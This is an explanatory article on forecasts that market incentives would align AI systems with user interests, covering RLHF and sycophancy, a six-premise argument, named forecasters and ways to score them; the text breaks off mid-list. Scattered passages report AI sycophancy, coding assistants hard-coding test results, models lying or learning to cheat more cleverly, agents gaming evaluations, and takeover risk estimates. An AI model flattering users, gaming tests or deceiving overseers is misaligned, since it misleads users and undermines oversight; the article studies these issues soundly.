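# Forecasts that commercial incentives would align AI behavior with user interests

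## The claim that selling AI makes it safe

Some researchers, executives and commentators have predicted that companies will make AI systems safe and trustworthy without being forced to, because such systems sell better. The prediction mostly concerns large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell them as chatbots and work assistants.

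A software firm that buys a coding assistant is the best case for the prediction. When the assistant writes code that fails, engineers lose hours finding the error, and a manager who sees enough lost hours cancels the contract. The seller earns more by fixing the assistant, so seller and customer both want code that works.

A lonely man might talk every evening to a chatbot that praises his plans and takes his side in every quarrel. He enjoys this, rates the answers highly and renews his subscription, while his friends hear from him less and less. The seller earns more from behavior that leaves the customer worse off, and no cancelled subscription gives it a reason to change.

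### Alignment, user interests and commercial incentive

An AI system is aligned when its behavior matches what the people it should serve intend and would endorse, without unacceptable harm to others. A system that helps a customer defraud a stranger is therefore not aligned, even though it does what the customer intends.

User interests are what users, on reflection, judge to be good for them, which can differ from what they click on, rate highly or return to. A commercial incentive is any effect of a system's behavior on its seller's expected profit, through sales, reputation, or legal and insurance costs.

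Suppose the lonely man asks the chatbot whether he was right to walk out of his brother's wedding. It could assure him that he was, or ask how the evening looked to his brother. That night he would choose the assurance, and the seller would have a record of only that choice, but a year later he might well think he had needed the question.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's behavior shows), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests (what is objectively best for the person), and values. Clicks and renewals are revealed preferences. Gabriel objects to using these as a guide because people choose badly when they don't know a choice will hurt them, are addicted, or care far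 more about this evening than next year. People also adjust their wants to what they expect from life, so a person with few chances may ask for very little. Relying on a person's own considered judgment avoids having to settle what a good life is, but it leaves some cases open, such as a person who thinks carefully and still prefers to be flattered.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about even a click on a link, which need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect that person's values. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a seller who maximizes engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, also serves its users if the time they spend is proportional to the benefit they get. The coding assistant comes close to meeting that condition, but the wedding conversation may not.

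Another difficulty arises when the product changes what people want. Someone used to constant praise may come to sincerely prefer it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that testing only whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win compliance by shaping their wants. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

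### How user approval enters training

Users' approval shapes a chatbot through training as well as through sales, and the standard training method predates ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied this method to a model named InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and any score used in the same way as the reward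 model's is called a reward signal. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and researchers.

The mathematics explains why a slight taste among raters can matter a good deal. Researchers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

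P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If a request has only two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, and raters pick the flattering one 60% of the time, the formula scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. The idealized version of the last training step then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(β × 0.41), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. At β = 5, a model that gave the two answers equally often before this step will give the flattering one about 88% of the time afterward.

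Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result: training makes a behavior more common exactly when that behavior goes together with high reward among the original model's answers. They apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. If 60% of raters had preferred the frank answer, the same training would have made frankness more common. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on what raters favor and on which questions. Agreement is not in itself a sign of trouble. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use the word sycophancy only for validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, it is not sycophantic to tell a user that a correct sum is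 correct.

Human ratings are now one of several inputs to AI training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training alongside imitation of example answers and a newer method that bases the reward on checking the answer, for example by running tests on code. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o, explains that the company's reward signals assess whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. Just before release, OpenAI gathers users' opinions again through an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

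### Three theses of alignment by default

People who expect "alignment by default" may mean any of three things, and some forecasters give each its own probability.

The techniques thesis is that developers who use ordinary training methods with ordinary care will produce aligned systems, whatever the market rewards. The online essay *Alignment will happen by default* is an example. It cites the conduct of existing models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, and asks why models that have never had thoughts of taking over should suddenly start.

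The forecast about commercial incentives is the market thesis. According to this thesis, the usual methods may fall short, but ordinary competition to sell useful products is enough to produce aligned AI, with no special regulation or coordination. Under the government thesis, markets may fall short too, but familiar public tools such as safety standards, audits and new liability rules close the gap.

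Keeping these theses apart changes what counts as evidence. A well-behaved model does not by itself support the market thesis, because its developers might have trained it with equal care if nobody had been buying. If a company fixes a chatbot because a new statute requires it, that supports the government thesis. Lawsuits are harder to classify. A claim under general law, of the kind a toaster maker also faces, is an ordinary cost of business and so counts as a commercial incentive, while a duty that legislators write specifically for AI does not.

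### The argument in six premises

The market thesis borrows from the economics of product safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers can find out before release or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, buyers who prefer safety will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. Such a product also damages the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has good reason to spend money on safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, and they thought AI companies have weaker incentives of this kind than companies in other industries.

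For AI the reasoning needs six premises:

1. Reward: what users and buyers reward is what serves users' interests.
2. Repair: sellers notice faults and fix the cause, not only the symptom.
3. Cost: a seller whose system harms its users loses money by it.
4. Judgment: buyers can tell a reliable system from one that only seems reliable.
5. Payer: the party who pays the seller is the party whose interests the system should serve.
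6. Carry-over: meeting customers' demands also removes faults they never see and harms to people who are not customers.

If all six premises held in every market, the market thesis would follow. But a premise can hold in one market and fail in another, and a strong premise can sometimes make up for a weak one. For example, where buyers judge badly, a court may still make the seller pay.

If the reward premise is true, people should still endorse, a year later, the answers they rated highly at first, and chatbot versions that win A/B tests should also do better on outside measures of how users fare. If it is false, approval and benefit should diverge, most visibly among users who arrive with a mistaken belief or a bad plan, because the answer that pleases them differs from the one that helps them. Coding is a weaker test of the premise than conversation, because a program that crashes neither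 pleases nor helps the user.

A coding assistant might make a failing test pass by writing the expected result straight into the program. The seller can block that one trick, which will stop the complaints, or change the training so that passing a test without solving the problem no longer earns a reward. Where the premise holds, sellers find faults early and change the training that produced them, and the faults do not return in another form in the next model. Where it fails, customers or journalists find the faults first, and sellers issue one patch after another. Sellers can fall short in good faith. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a company may be overconfident about its own system and spend too little on reducing the risk.

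*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the premise that unsafe AI costs firms money. In the model, several competing firms, such as travel agencies, rent a language model from one provider and use it to serve customers. Each agency's profit is its sales minus production costs, the provider's fee, its own safety spending, and the costs of accidents. For example, a chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, damaging the agency's reputation or leading to a penalty. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit, which supports the market thesis. The provider, however, may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate do not fully reflect the value its safety work creates. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real firms,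 and the model excludes catastrophic risks.

If the premise that harm is costly to AI companies is true, a harmful incident would lead to lost customers, lower prices, damages or higher insurance premiums, and together these would exceed what the harmful behavior had earned. Revenue that kept rising through the incident would be a sign that the premise is false, and this could easily happen if the behavior that hurt users also kept them paying.

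Buyers struggle to judge products that nobody can inspect. Askell and colleagues compare complex machine learning models with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality with confidence even after using it. Medical advice is the usual example, because a patient who recovers may never learn whether the advice helped. Quality can be hard to judge even in coding, which looks easier. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an AI agent that devotes computing capacity to passing performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. If buyers judge AI systems well, prices and market shares will track reliability as independent testers measure it. Otherwise, confident and polished systems will sell about as well as reliable ones, and buyers will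 learn the difference from accidents.

The payer premise is trivially true of a subscriber who pays for her own assistant. It is less obvious for an employer who buys one for the staff, or an advertiser whose money keeps a chatbot free. In Tsoy's example, the travel agency pays the provider, but the travelers talk to the AI. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes that AI companies build models that reflect the companies' own incentives, which need not match those of any user. The premise would gain support if sellers paid by third parties treated users as well as sellers paid by users do. It would lose support if chatbots steered people toward whatever the payer sells, especially if they did so more as the payer's share of revenue grew.

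The claim that selling AI makes it safe depends heavily on the idea that the safety customers demand will also cover harms they cannot see and people who are not customers. Sometimes it clearly does. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Buyers who insist on working brakes protect pedestrians too. But they also mention software that estimates the risk an accused person poses before trial. Bias in such a tool hurts the accused, and the authority that bought it may not notice. According to *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the same problem arises with deceptive product claims and disinformation, which typically harm the public while the organizations that deploy the systems escape the consequences unless a court finds them liable.

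In Pinter's model, a market can discipline AI agents and still leave a danger shared by all firms. The agents value their firm's profit, but they also value a score, such as a passed test, that the owner would not pay for. When they divert computing capacity toward the score, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labor, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. But diversion across the whole economy raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm, and each investor in AI capacity takes that probability as given. The prospect of the loss also weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work, because it lowers the expected return on that work without changing the value of the score.

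If the good behavior that customers reward carries over to everything else a model does, models that satisfy demanding customers should behave equally well whether or not anyone checks, and harm to outsiders should fall as the products improve. Otherwise, visible quality will rise while hidden faults and harm to outsiders persist. Sales figures are a poor guide to whether this carry-over happens, because a fault that no customer has noticed does not affect sales.

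## Who predicted it, and what would count as a hit

The market thesis has no founding text. People have argued for parts of it in interviews, newsletters and forum threads, usually while debating whether AI might kill everyone. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave one of the plainest versions in June 2023, when Griffiths (2023) interviewed the speakers before a public debate in Toronto. In 2026 the blogger Nicholas Decker reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI Alignment is the Default*.

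The safety researcher Rohin Shah explained his optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He was leading alignment work at Google DeepMind by December 2025, when the careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him. Bergal's *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) summarized the 2019 interview series, whose five interviewees included Shah and the researcher Adam Gleave.

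Four other forecasters belong with them: Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy; Andrew Critch, a safety researcher; Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress; and Strawberry Calm, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The table's last column lists the premises each prediction depends on, whether or not the forecaster stated them.

| Who and when | Prediction | Mechanism | Premises needed |
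|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun to Griffiths, June 2023 | Nobody will build dangerous AI by default | People do not want dangerous machines, and developers stop if a design proves unsafe | Reward, repair, cost, judgment, carry-over |
| Haydn Belfield | A model has to be safe in order to sell | Buyers refuse unsafe models | Cost, judgment, carry-over |
| Andrew Critch, 2020 | Industry will align systems with single users unprompted | The user is the customer | Reward, repair, judgment, payer |
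| Matthew Barnett, after the release of GPT-4 | Customers and regulators will shape AI values more than developers do | Firms that ignore demand lose to firms that meet it | Reward, judgment, payer |
| Decker, 2026 | Alignment will happen by default | The work that makes a system capable also aligns it | Repair, carry-over |
| Strawberry Calm | About 30% that markets suffice where ordinary techniques do not | Firms compete to sell useful, reliable, harmless products | All six |
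| Rohin Shah to AI Impacts, August 2019 | About 90% that AI working against humans will not cause extinction | Progress is gradual and researchers fix faults as they appear | Repair |
| Adam Gleave in Bergal, 2019 | Little work on reliability until strong outside pressure arrives | Researchers respond to pressure more than to foresight | Cost, judgment |
| Rohin Shah to 80,000 Hours, December 2025 | Ordinary techniques will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment | Developers see many problems early and work on them | Repair |

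### Dangerous machines will find no buyers

LeCun said in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since nobody had yet invented either one. Engineers later spent enormous resources on making turbojets reliable, and he expects a similar effort for AI. He told Griffiths that companies would make this effort because "if they're dangerous, people will not want them." He also said that only someone with bad intentions has an incentive to build a dangerous machine, and that if nobody can make human-level AI safe, nobody will build it.

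He made the same point to reporters in Paris that month and opposed regulation that would hold back research, according to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. But at a Yale summit the same week, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

Belfield's version fits in one sentence: "If your model is going to sell, it has to be safe."

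Both versions depend on who is in danger. A driver avoids a car with bad brakes because he will be sitting in it. A shopkeeper who buys software to write fake reviews is in no danger from it and wants it because of what it does to other people. Buyers may also fail to see a danger to themselves, or like the thing that is hurting them. LeCun's sentence therefore relies on the reward, judgment and carry-over premises.

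As a historical example, he says that in the 1950s people thought seriously about nuclear-powered cars and the US government funded Project Orion to build a nuclear-powered rocket, but both ideas were abandoned because they were too dangerous. But Orion had no market of ordinary buyers, and a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which the rocket needed to fly. The example supports his belief that people can abandon a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show buyers forcing anyone to do so.

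LeCun also told Griffiths that chatbots like ChatGPT are intrinsically unsafe, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace large language models within five years. Yet people wanted ChatGPT in 2023. He can answer that the 2023 chatbots were too weak to do great harm, and that his warning was about versions scaled up to human-level intelligence, which he did not think scaling could produce. Since then, companies have sold far more capable models of the same kind to a growing number of customers, so either the danger he had in mind has not yet arrived or it has not deterred buyers.

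Even if the analogy with jets is right, it suggests that AI would become safe only after harming a great many customers. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become very safe. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during this trial and error. LeCun concedes that working at Meta influences his opinion to some extent, though he says that outsiders misunderstand the company's real motives.

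In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shares LeCun's optimism for a different reason. He writes that people have feared their own inventions since the myth of Prometheus, and that these old fears are no substitute for analysis. His argument relies on past false alarms and does not depend on any of the six premises. It is also weak, because a list of false alarms leaves out warnings that proved right, such as the warning that airships were too dangerous for mass transport.

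### Companies supply what customers want

Barnett expects customers and the law to help shape the values of AI systems, because a company that ignores its customers loses them to a competitor and the law limits what it can sell. Many people who worry about AI assume instead that the first team to build a general AI, one that can do most of what humans can, will decide what it values. Barnett expects systems to become more general by degrees, with no clear first general AI, and companies to sell each new system under the usual constraints.

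He sees these constraints already at work on GPT-4 and thinks that developers' own values will play a fairly minor role. He allows for exceptions. The cost of training favors a few large firms, which weakens competition. A government might take over development, and developers may become rich enough to wield political power.

Barnett's forecast could come true even if the market thesis is false. He assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of giving a system the values somebody chooses, so his forecast does not need the repair premise, and he counts on regulation as well as customers. He does not claim that customers will choose well, and he treats alignment with human values as separate from moral goodness. For example, an AI that a lonely man keeps subscribing to because it tells him he was right would fit Barnett's forecast.

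In 2020, Critch made a narrower claim, that industry would align a system with its single user without outside prompting. This is plausible where the user is also the buyer, because the seller then has a direct reason to build a system that does what the user wants. The claim doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

### Alignment as part of capability

Customers hardly figure in Decker's argument, although he sounds like a believer in the market thesis. He argues against *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause development at a high level of capability, use the existing systems to study alignment, and only then proceed. He writes that "An aligned AI is simply a capable one" because he sees no difference in kind between training a model to solve a coding problem and training it not to kill people. In both cases, developers are getting it to do what they want.

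His model is aviation safety. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, the authorities order inspections, and engineers look for the next fault before it causes a crash. He doubts that anyone can usefully study the safety of a system that does not exist yet.

His readers disputed this. One replied that when developers train a model to behave well, they cannot tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what behavior they expect. The same reader pointed out that a company can save money and release before its competitors by not monitoring its models. Another thought the whole disagreement depended on whether current models already do what users would want or only follow the literal wording of a request.

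Decker's view of competition is also hard to reconcile with the market thesis. He writes that delaying a release to fix a fault is a privilege of companies with market power, and he would rather have a monopoly than several companies taking risks to catch up. If he is right that faults get fixed, it will be because of the engineers and the lack of rivals, so his claim belongs mostly with the techniques thesis.

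*ceselder's shortform* quotes the claim that misalignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Companies don't want a product that leaks a user's personal data or writes the expected test results into the code. ceselder agrees only in part, because some research may matter a great deal for the worst risks without adding to profits. This includes studying how models work internally and preventing scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. A company could spend the same money on making its model more engaging.

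Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that safety and profit need not conflict, but expresses doubt that "purely profit-driven solutions" can deal with existential threats from misaligned systems or with authoritarian rule entrenched by surveillance.

### The forecasts that came with numbers

Strawberry Calm separates the techniques, market and government theses and gives a rough probability for each:

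- 15% that ordinary techniques are enough
- 30% that market incentives are enough where techniques are not
- 20% that familiar government measures are enough where markets are not
- 35% that alignment needs something more unusual

The four figures add up to 100%, so the 30% is best read as a share of all outcomes. If techniques alone are not enough, the chance that markets suffice is then 0.30 / 0.85, or about 35%. The chance that ordinary techniques and ordinary markets are enough is 15% + 30% = 45%, so even an author who takes the market thesis seriously gives it less than even odds.

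A reader objected that markets could hardly add so much, because researchers already have a strong reason not to build something that kills them. The reader also argued that regulation, not the market, gives companies a reason to avoid harmful products.

Shah told AI Impacts in August 2019 that he put the chance at about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from the people who then worked on AI risk for the sake of the far future. He called the number extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions. His forecast is about extinction rather than user interests, so it would count as a hit even in a world full of chatbots that flatter and mislead their users, as long as humanity survived.

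Shah's reasoning does not involve customers. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. Researchers would then fix the cause instead of hiding the symptom and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied a great deal once people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. He also expected institutions to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

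Bergal challenges this view by noting that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, generally expected commercial and other incentives to push people toward quick workarounds. Shah said historical studies of how people have dealt with new technologies could change his mind.

Gleave told the interviewers that the research community seemed almost obsessed with flashy results and would not focus on safe, reliable systems until it faced "really strong external or commercial pressures". He believed that some valuable applications would force researchers to solve narrow versions of the safety problems. He thought self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that their dangers were very obvious. On his prediction, commercial pressure does improve safety, but it comes late and works best where the dangers are obvious.

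By December 2025 Shah's conclusion had changed little. He told 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, that ordinary alignment techniques would probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. One reason was that developers might train a model on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, so a model that learned to cheat would probably learn to pursue a high score over that period. An ambition to take over the world would require much longer-term goals. He granted that cheating on short tasks might generalize to longer ones, and that a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

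Although an optimist, Shah gave little weight to the good behavior of current models. He had worried from the start about overseeing systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and today's systems are not yet like that. Anyone who cites a polite and useful chatbot as proof that the market has solved alignment has to answer this point.

Shah did see one way competition might help. Scorecards such as AI Lab Watch rate companies on how well they guard against catastrophes. If the companies accepted such a scorecard as fair, they might compete to advertise themselves as the safest. He was not sure the scorecards did any good yet. The idea assumes that buyers cannot judge safety on their own and need someone to do it for them. He put less faith in companies' public promises, which they can drop later.

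Paul Christiano, another of the 2019 interviewees and a co-inventor of RLHF, is more alarmed. In 2019 he mentioned the common view that researchers would try many things, run into problems and probably solve them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. That figure does not directly contradict Shah's 90%, because Shah assumed that researchers would respond to the problems they saw. But Christiano does challenge that assumption, on which Shah's optimism rests.

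### The early dissent

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could push AI companies to spend too little on safety. They said responsible development might require the companies to solve a collective action problem, in which everyone does worse because each party follows its own interest.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Two companies can each test a new model for three months or release it at once. If both test, each earns 6. If one releases early while the other tests, the early company earns 8 and the other 2. If both release early, each earns 4. Each company earns more by releasing early whatever the other does (8 instead of 6, or 4 instead of 2), so both release early and earn 4 each.

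Now suppose that an untested model costs its maker 3 in cancelled contracts, damaged reputation and court awards. Releasing early alone then earns 5, and releasing early together earns 1. Testing becomes the better choice whether the other company tests (6 against 5) or releases early (2 against 1). With these payoffs, any cost above 2 is enough. According to the market thesis, such costs are usually large enough to change the companies' choice, but the dissenters doubt it.

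Those costs don't always reach the company. Some faults stay hidden from buyers or harm only people who aren't customers. A company that needs a success this quarter may care little about its reputation in five years. Courts act after the harm, and only if the victim can trace it to the seller. They also cannot collect more than a company owns, so a firm with $10 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one.

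Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who argued against LeCun in the Toronto debate, thought the failure had already happened. He told Griffiths that thinkers had advised for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet, teaching it to code or teaching it to manipulate people, and that commercial pressure had led companies to do all three. He also described how people would gradually lose control even if every system obeyed its owner, because companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them, and the same goes for managers and then for chief executives. This is a more serious problem for the carry-over premise than a hidden fault, because the harm comes from products that work.

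The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that customers punish misalignment even when they notice it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 podcast, he gives two examples from OpenAI: GPT-4o, which flattered its users and which some still want back, and o3, a reasoning model that lied but was used because it was the smartest available. He accepts that customers want reliability, which he thinks partly explains Anthropic's success, but he believes they want capability more. Two examples he chose himself cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a useful test would be to look at what buyers do when the more capable product is also less honest.

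### Rules for scoring the forecasts

Scoring a prediction requires a date by which it should have come true, an outcome that people on both sides could recognize, a comparison case, and an account of what caused the outcome. The same rules apply to the dissenters' predictions.

Among these forecasts, only LeCun's bet against large language models has a deadline, June 2028. We can judge the others only by how things stand in October 2026. This favors forecasts that a disaster would not happen, because they look right until the disaster occurs. It also puts forecasts of slow improvement, like that of the jet engine, at a disadvantage, because they might look wrong for decades before coming true.

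Testing these forecasts requires replacing words like "safe" and "aligned" with observable outcomes. If LeCun is right that people don't want dangerous machines, a product's sales will fall behind its competitors' after testers or journalists show that it hurts its users. Barnett's forecast implies that companies with similar customers will sell AI that behaves similarly, even if their leaders hold different convictions. If Gleave is right, companies will usually begin serious work on a fault after lost contracts, lawsuits or bad press.

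A comparison case shows what would have happened without commercial incentives. Chatbots may become more accurate because newer models are better at everything, not because of the market. One useful comparison is a single company in two markets, such as a developer selling a coding assistant to businesses and a chatbot to lonely people. Another is two chatbots with the same fault, only one of which made the news. Bergal proposes looking for cases in which technologists corrected their software even though this went against their short-term profit. If a company makes such a fix without outside pressure, present sales cannot explain it, so the company is acting on its developers' convictions or its hopes for the longer run.

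Aviation, which both LeCun and Decker cite, shows why the cause matters. Passengers prefer safe airlines, which gives airlines a commercial incentive to avoid crashes. But Decker's own account of how flying became safe includes compulsory inspections. The good safety record alone doesn't show whether airlines would have inspected engines as thoroughly without being required to. The example supports the government thesis at least as well as the market thesis.

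The credit for a good outcome can go to three causes:

- Lost custom: customers left, or the company acted because it expected them to leave. This counts fully for the market thesis.
- Law and publicity: the company acted after a lawsuit, an investigation, a new statute or bad press. A statute written for AI counts for the government thesis. Ordinary lawsuits and bad press count for the market thesis, though they show that courts or journalists had to do what customers did not.
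- The developers' own convictions: they would have done it in any case. This counts for neither thesis.

The order of events is often the best evidence of why a company fixed a problem, because the company has every reason to credit its own convictions. A fix made before any complaint suggests conviction or foresight. One made after a wave of cancellations suggests that lost customers were the reason, and one made days after a regulator's letter suggests legal pressure. Where several causes were present, each gets part of the credit.

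According to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, cases of people using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to remove women's clothing from photographs first surfaced in May 2025. The practice surged around the new year. Over nine days Grok generated more than 4.4 million images, about 1.8 million of which sexualized women. xAI at first answered journalists with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". The essay attributes the company's later response entirely to financial and legal pressure.

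Months passed between the first cases and xAI's response, so moral conviction is an unlikely cause. Users were asking for the images, so refusing them was more likely to lose xAI customers than to win any. Law and publicity therefore deserve most of the credit.

The essay goes further and presents its incidents as cases in which companies invested in safety only after financial, legal or reputational damage. But a collection of incidents cannot show that companies always wait for damage, because it would leave out any company that found a fault in testing and quietly fixed it.

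### Why most of the forecasts cannot have a Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities often compare their records by the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Someone who gave an event a 0.9 chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25.

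Forecasters do best on this score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the average is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. When the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 averages 0.21, and one who exaggerates to 0.9 averages 0.25.

Most of the forecasts about AI and the market lack the probability that the formula needs. LeCun, Belfield, Barnett, Critch and Decker give none for their main claims. LeCun's bet on language models can be judged a hit or a miss in 2028, but applying the formula would require inventing a probability for him. A hit would also provide little evidence about commercial incentives, since buyers might drop language models for something more capable, whether or not it was safer.

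Strawberry Calm gave a 45% probability that techniques and markets together would align AI. That forecast would get a Brier score of about 0.30 if alignment did arrive that way and about 0.20 if it did not. But the forecast has no closing date, and there is no agreed test for whether AI has become permanently aligned.

Shah's 90% forecast has a number and an unmistakable outcome. Its Brier score would be 0.01 if humanity survives and 0.81 if it doesn't, though nobody would be left to record the 0.81. It is too early to award the 0.01, because a pessimist who expects a catastrophe in 2035 has not been wrong yet either. Shah's estimate also assumed no further effort from people already working on AI risk, but many of them, including Shah, kept working.

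Each of the six premises can still be judged roughly, market by market, as having held, failed, had mixed results, or not been properly tested by October 2026. If businesses cancel a coding assistant that cheats on tests, and its maker then changes the training so that the cheating stops, the cost and repair premises have held in that market. The same company might leave a flattering chatbot unchanged because its subscribers are happy, in which case the reward premise would have failed in the chatbot market.

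## What users reward and what is good for them

The argument for trusting users' choices starts from the premise that users know their own situations better than companies do. A woman who asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord knows what she wants from him, how long she has lived there and whether she can risk annoying him. The company that sells the chatbot knows only what she types. She uses her knowledge when she rates a reply highly or comes back the next day with another letter, so a company that trains its chatbot on her choices benefits from it without having to understand her life.

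Overriding an adult user's choice for her own good is paternalism. It requires claiming to know her interests better than she does, and people reasonably resent it. If she asks for encouragement on the morning of a job interview and gets a list of her weaknesses, she can fairly say that she didn't ask for one. AI companies are also poorly placed to choose for her, since they earn money from what she decides. Defenders of the reward premise can therefore admit that users sometimes choose badly. They need only hold that users choose better than anyone who might choose for them, and that they notice most of their mistakes in time.

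### An experiment that favors the users

The best experimental support for this view is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of thirty. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on a random draw, they then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

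The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Even so, chatting with it moved people away from their first thoughts. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart (a measure of how widely answers spread). After a chat, the gap was about a fifth smaller. On tasks with a right answer, chatting reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap between the two groups would grow.

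The more flattering chatbot supported the participant's leaning with 77% of the considerations it gave. The two groups ended up about as far apart after using it as they did without a chat. Flattery moved people toward their initial leaning, but the useful content of the ordinary chatbot's answers had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Users' ratings also went in the right direction, but only slightly. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference could be chance. The choice of language model mattered more to them than flattery. They rated GPT-5.2, the better adviser, 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o and asked to keep it about 5 percentage points more often.

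These conversations support the reward premise, but few people's pride depends on a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

### Longer visits, less benefit

Every chat in that experiment also ended within four minutes, so nobody could spend an evening on the chatbot and regret it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a person who can continue for as long as she likes and partly wishes she would stop.

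Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right. The host means well, and the company in their model likewise wants only to make its users happy. When it fails, it does so because it treats users' behavior as a record of their preferences.

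In the model, a user goes through a series of items such as posts or videos. Two parts of her mind decide whether she continues. One is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of her, and the other is reflective and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective part's preferences as what she really wants. Four numbers matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part while it is still interested.
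- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive part go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

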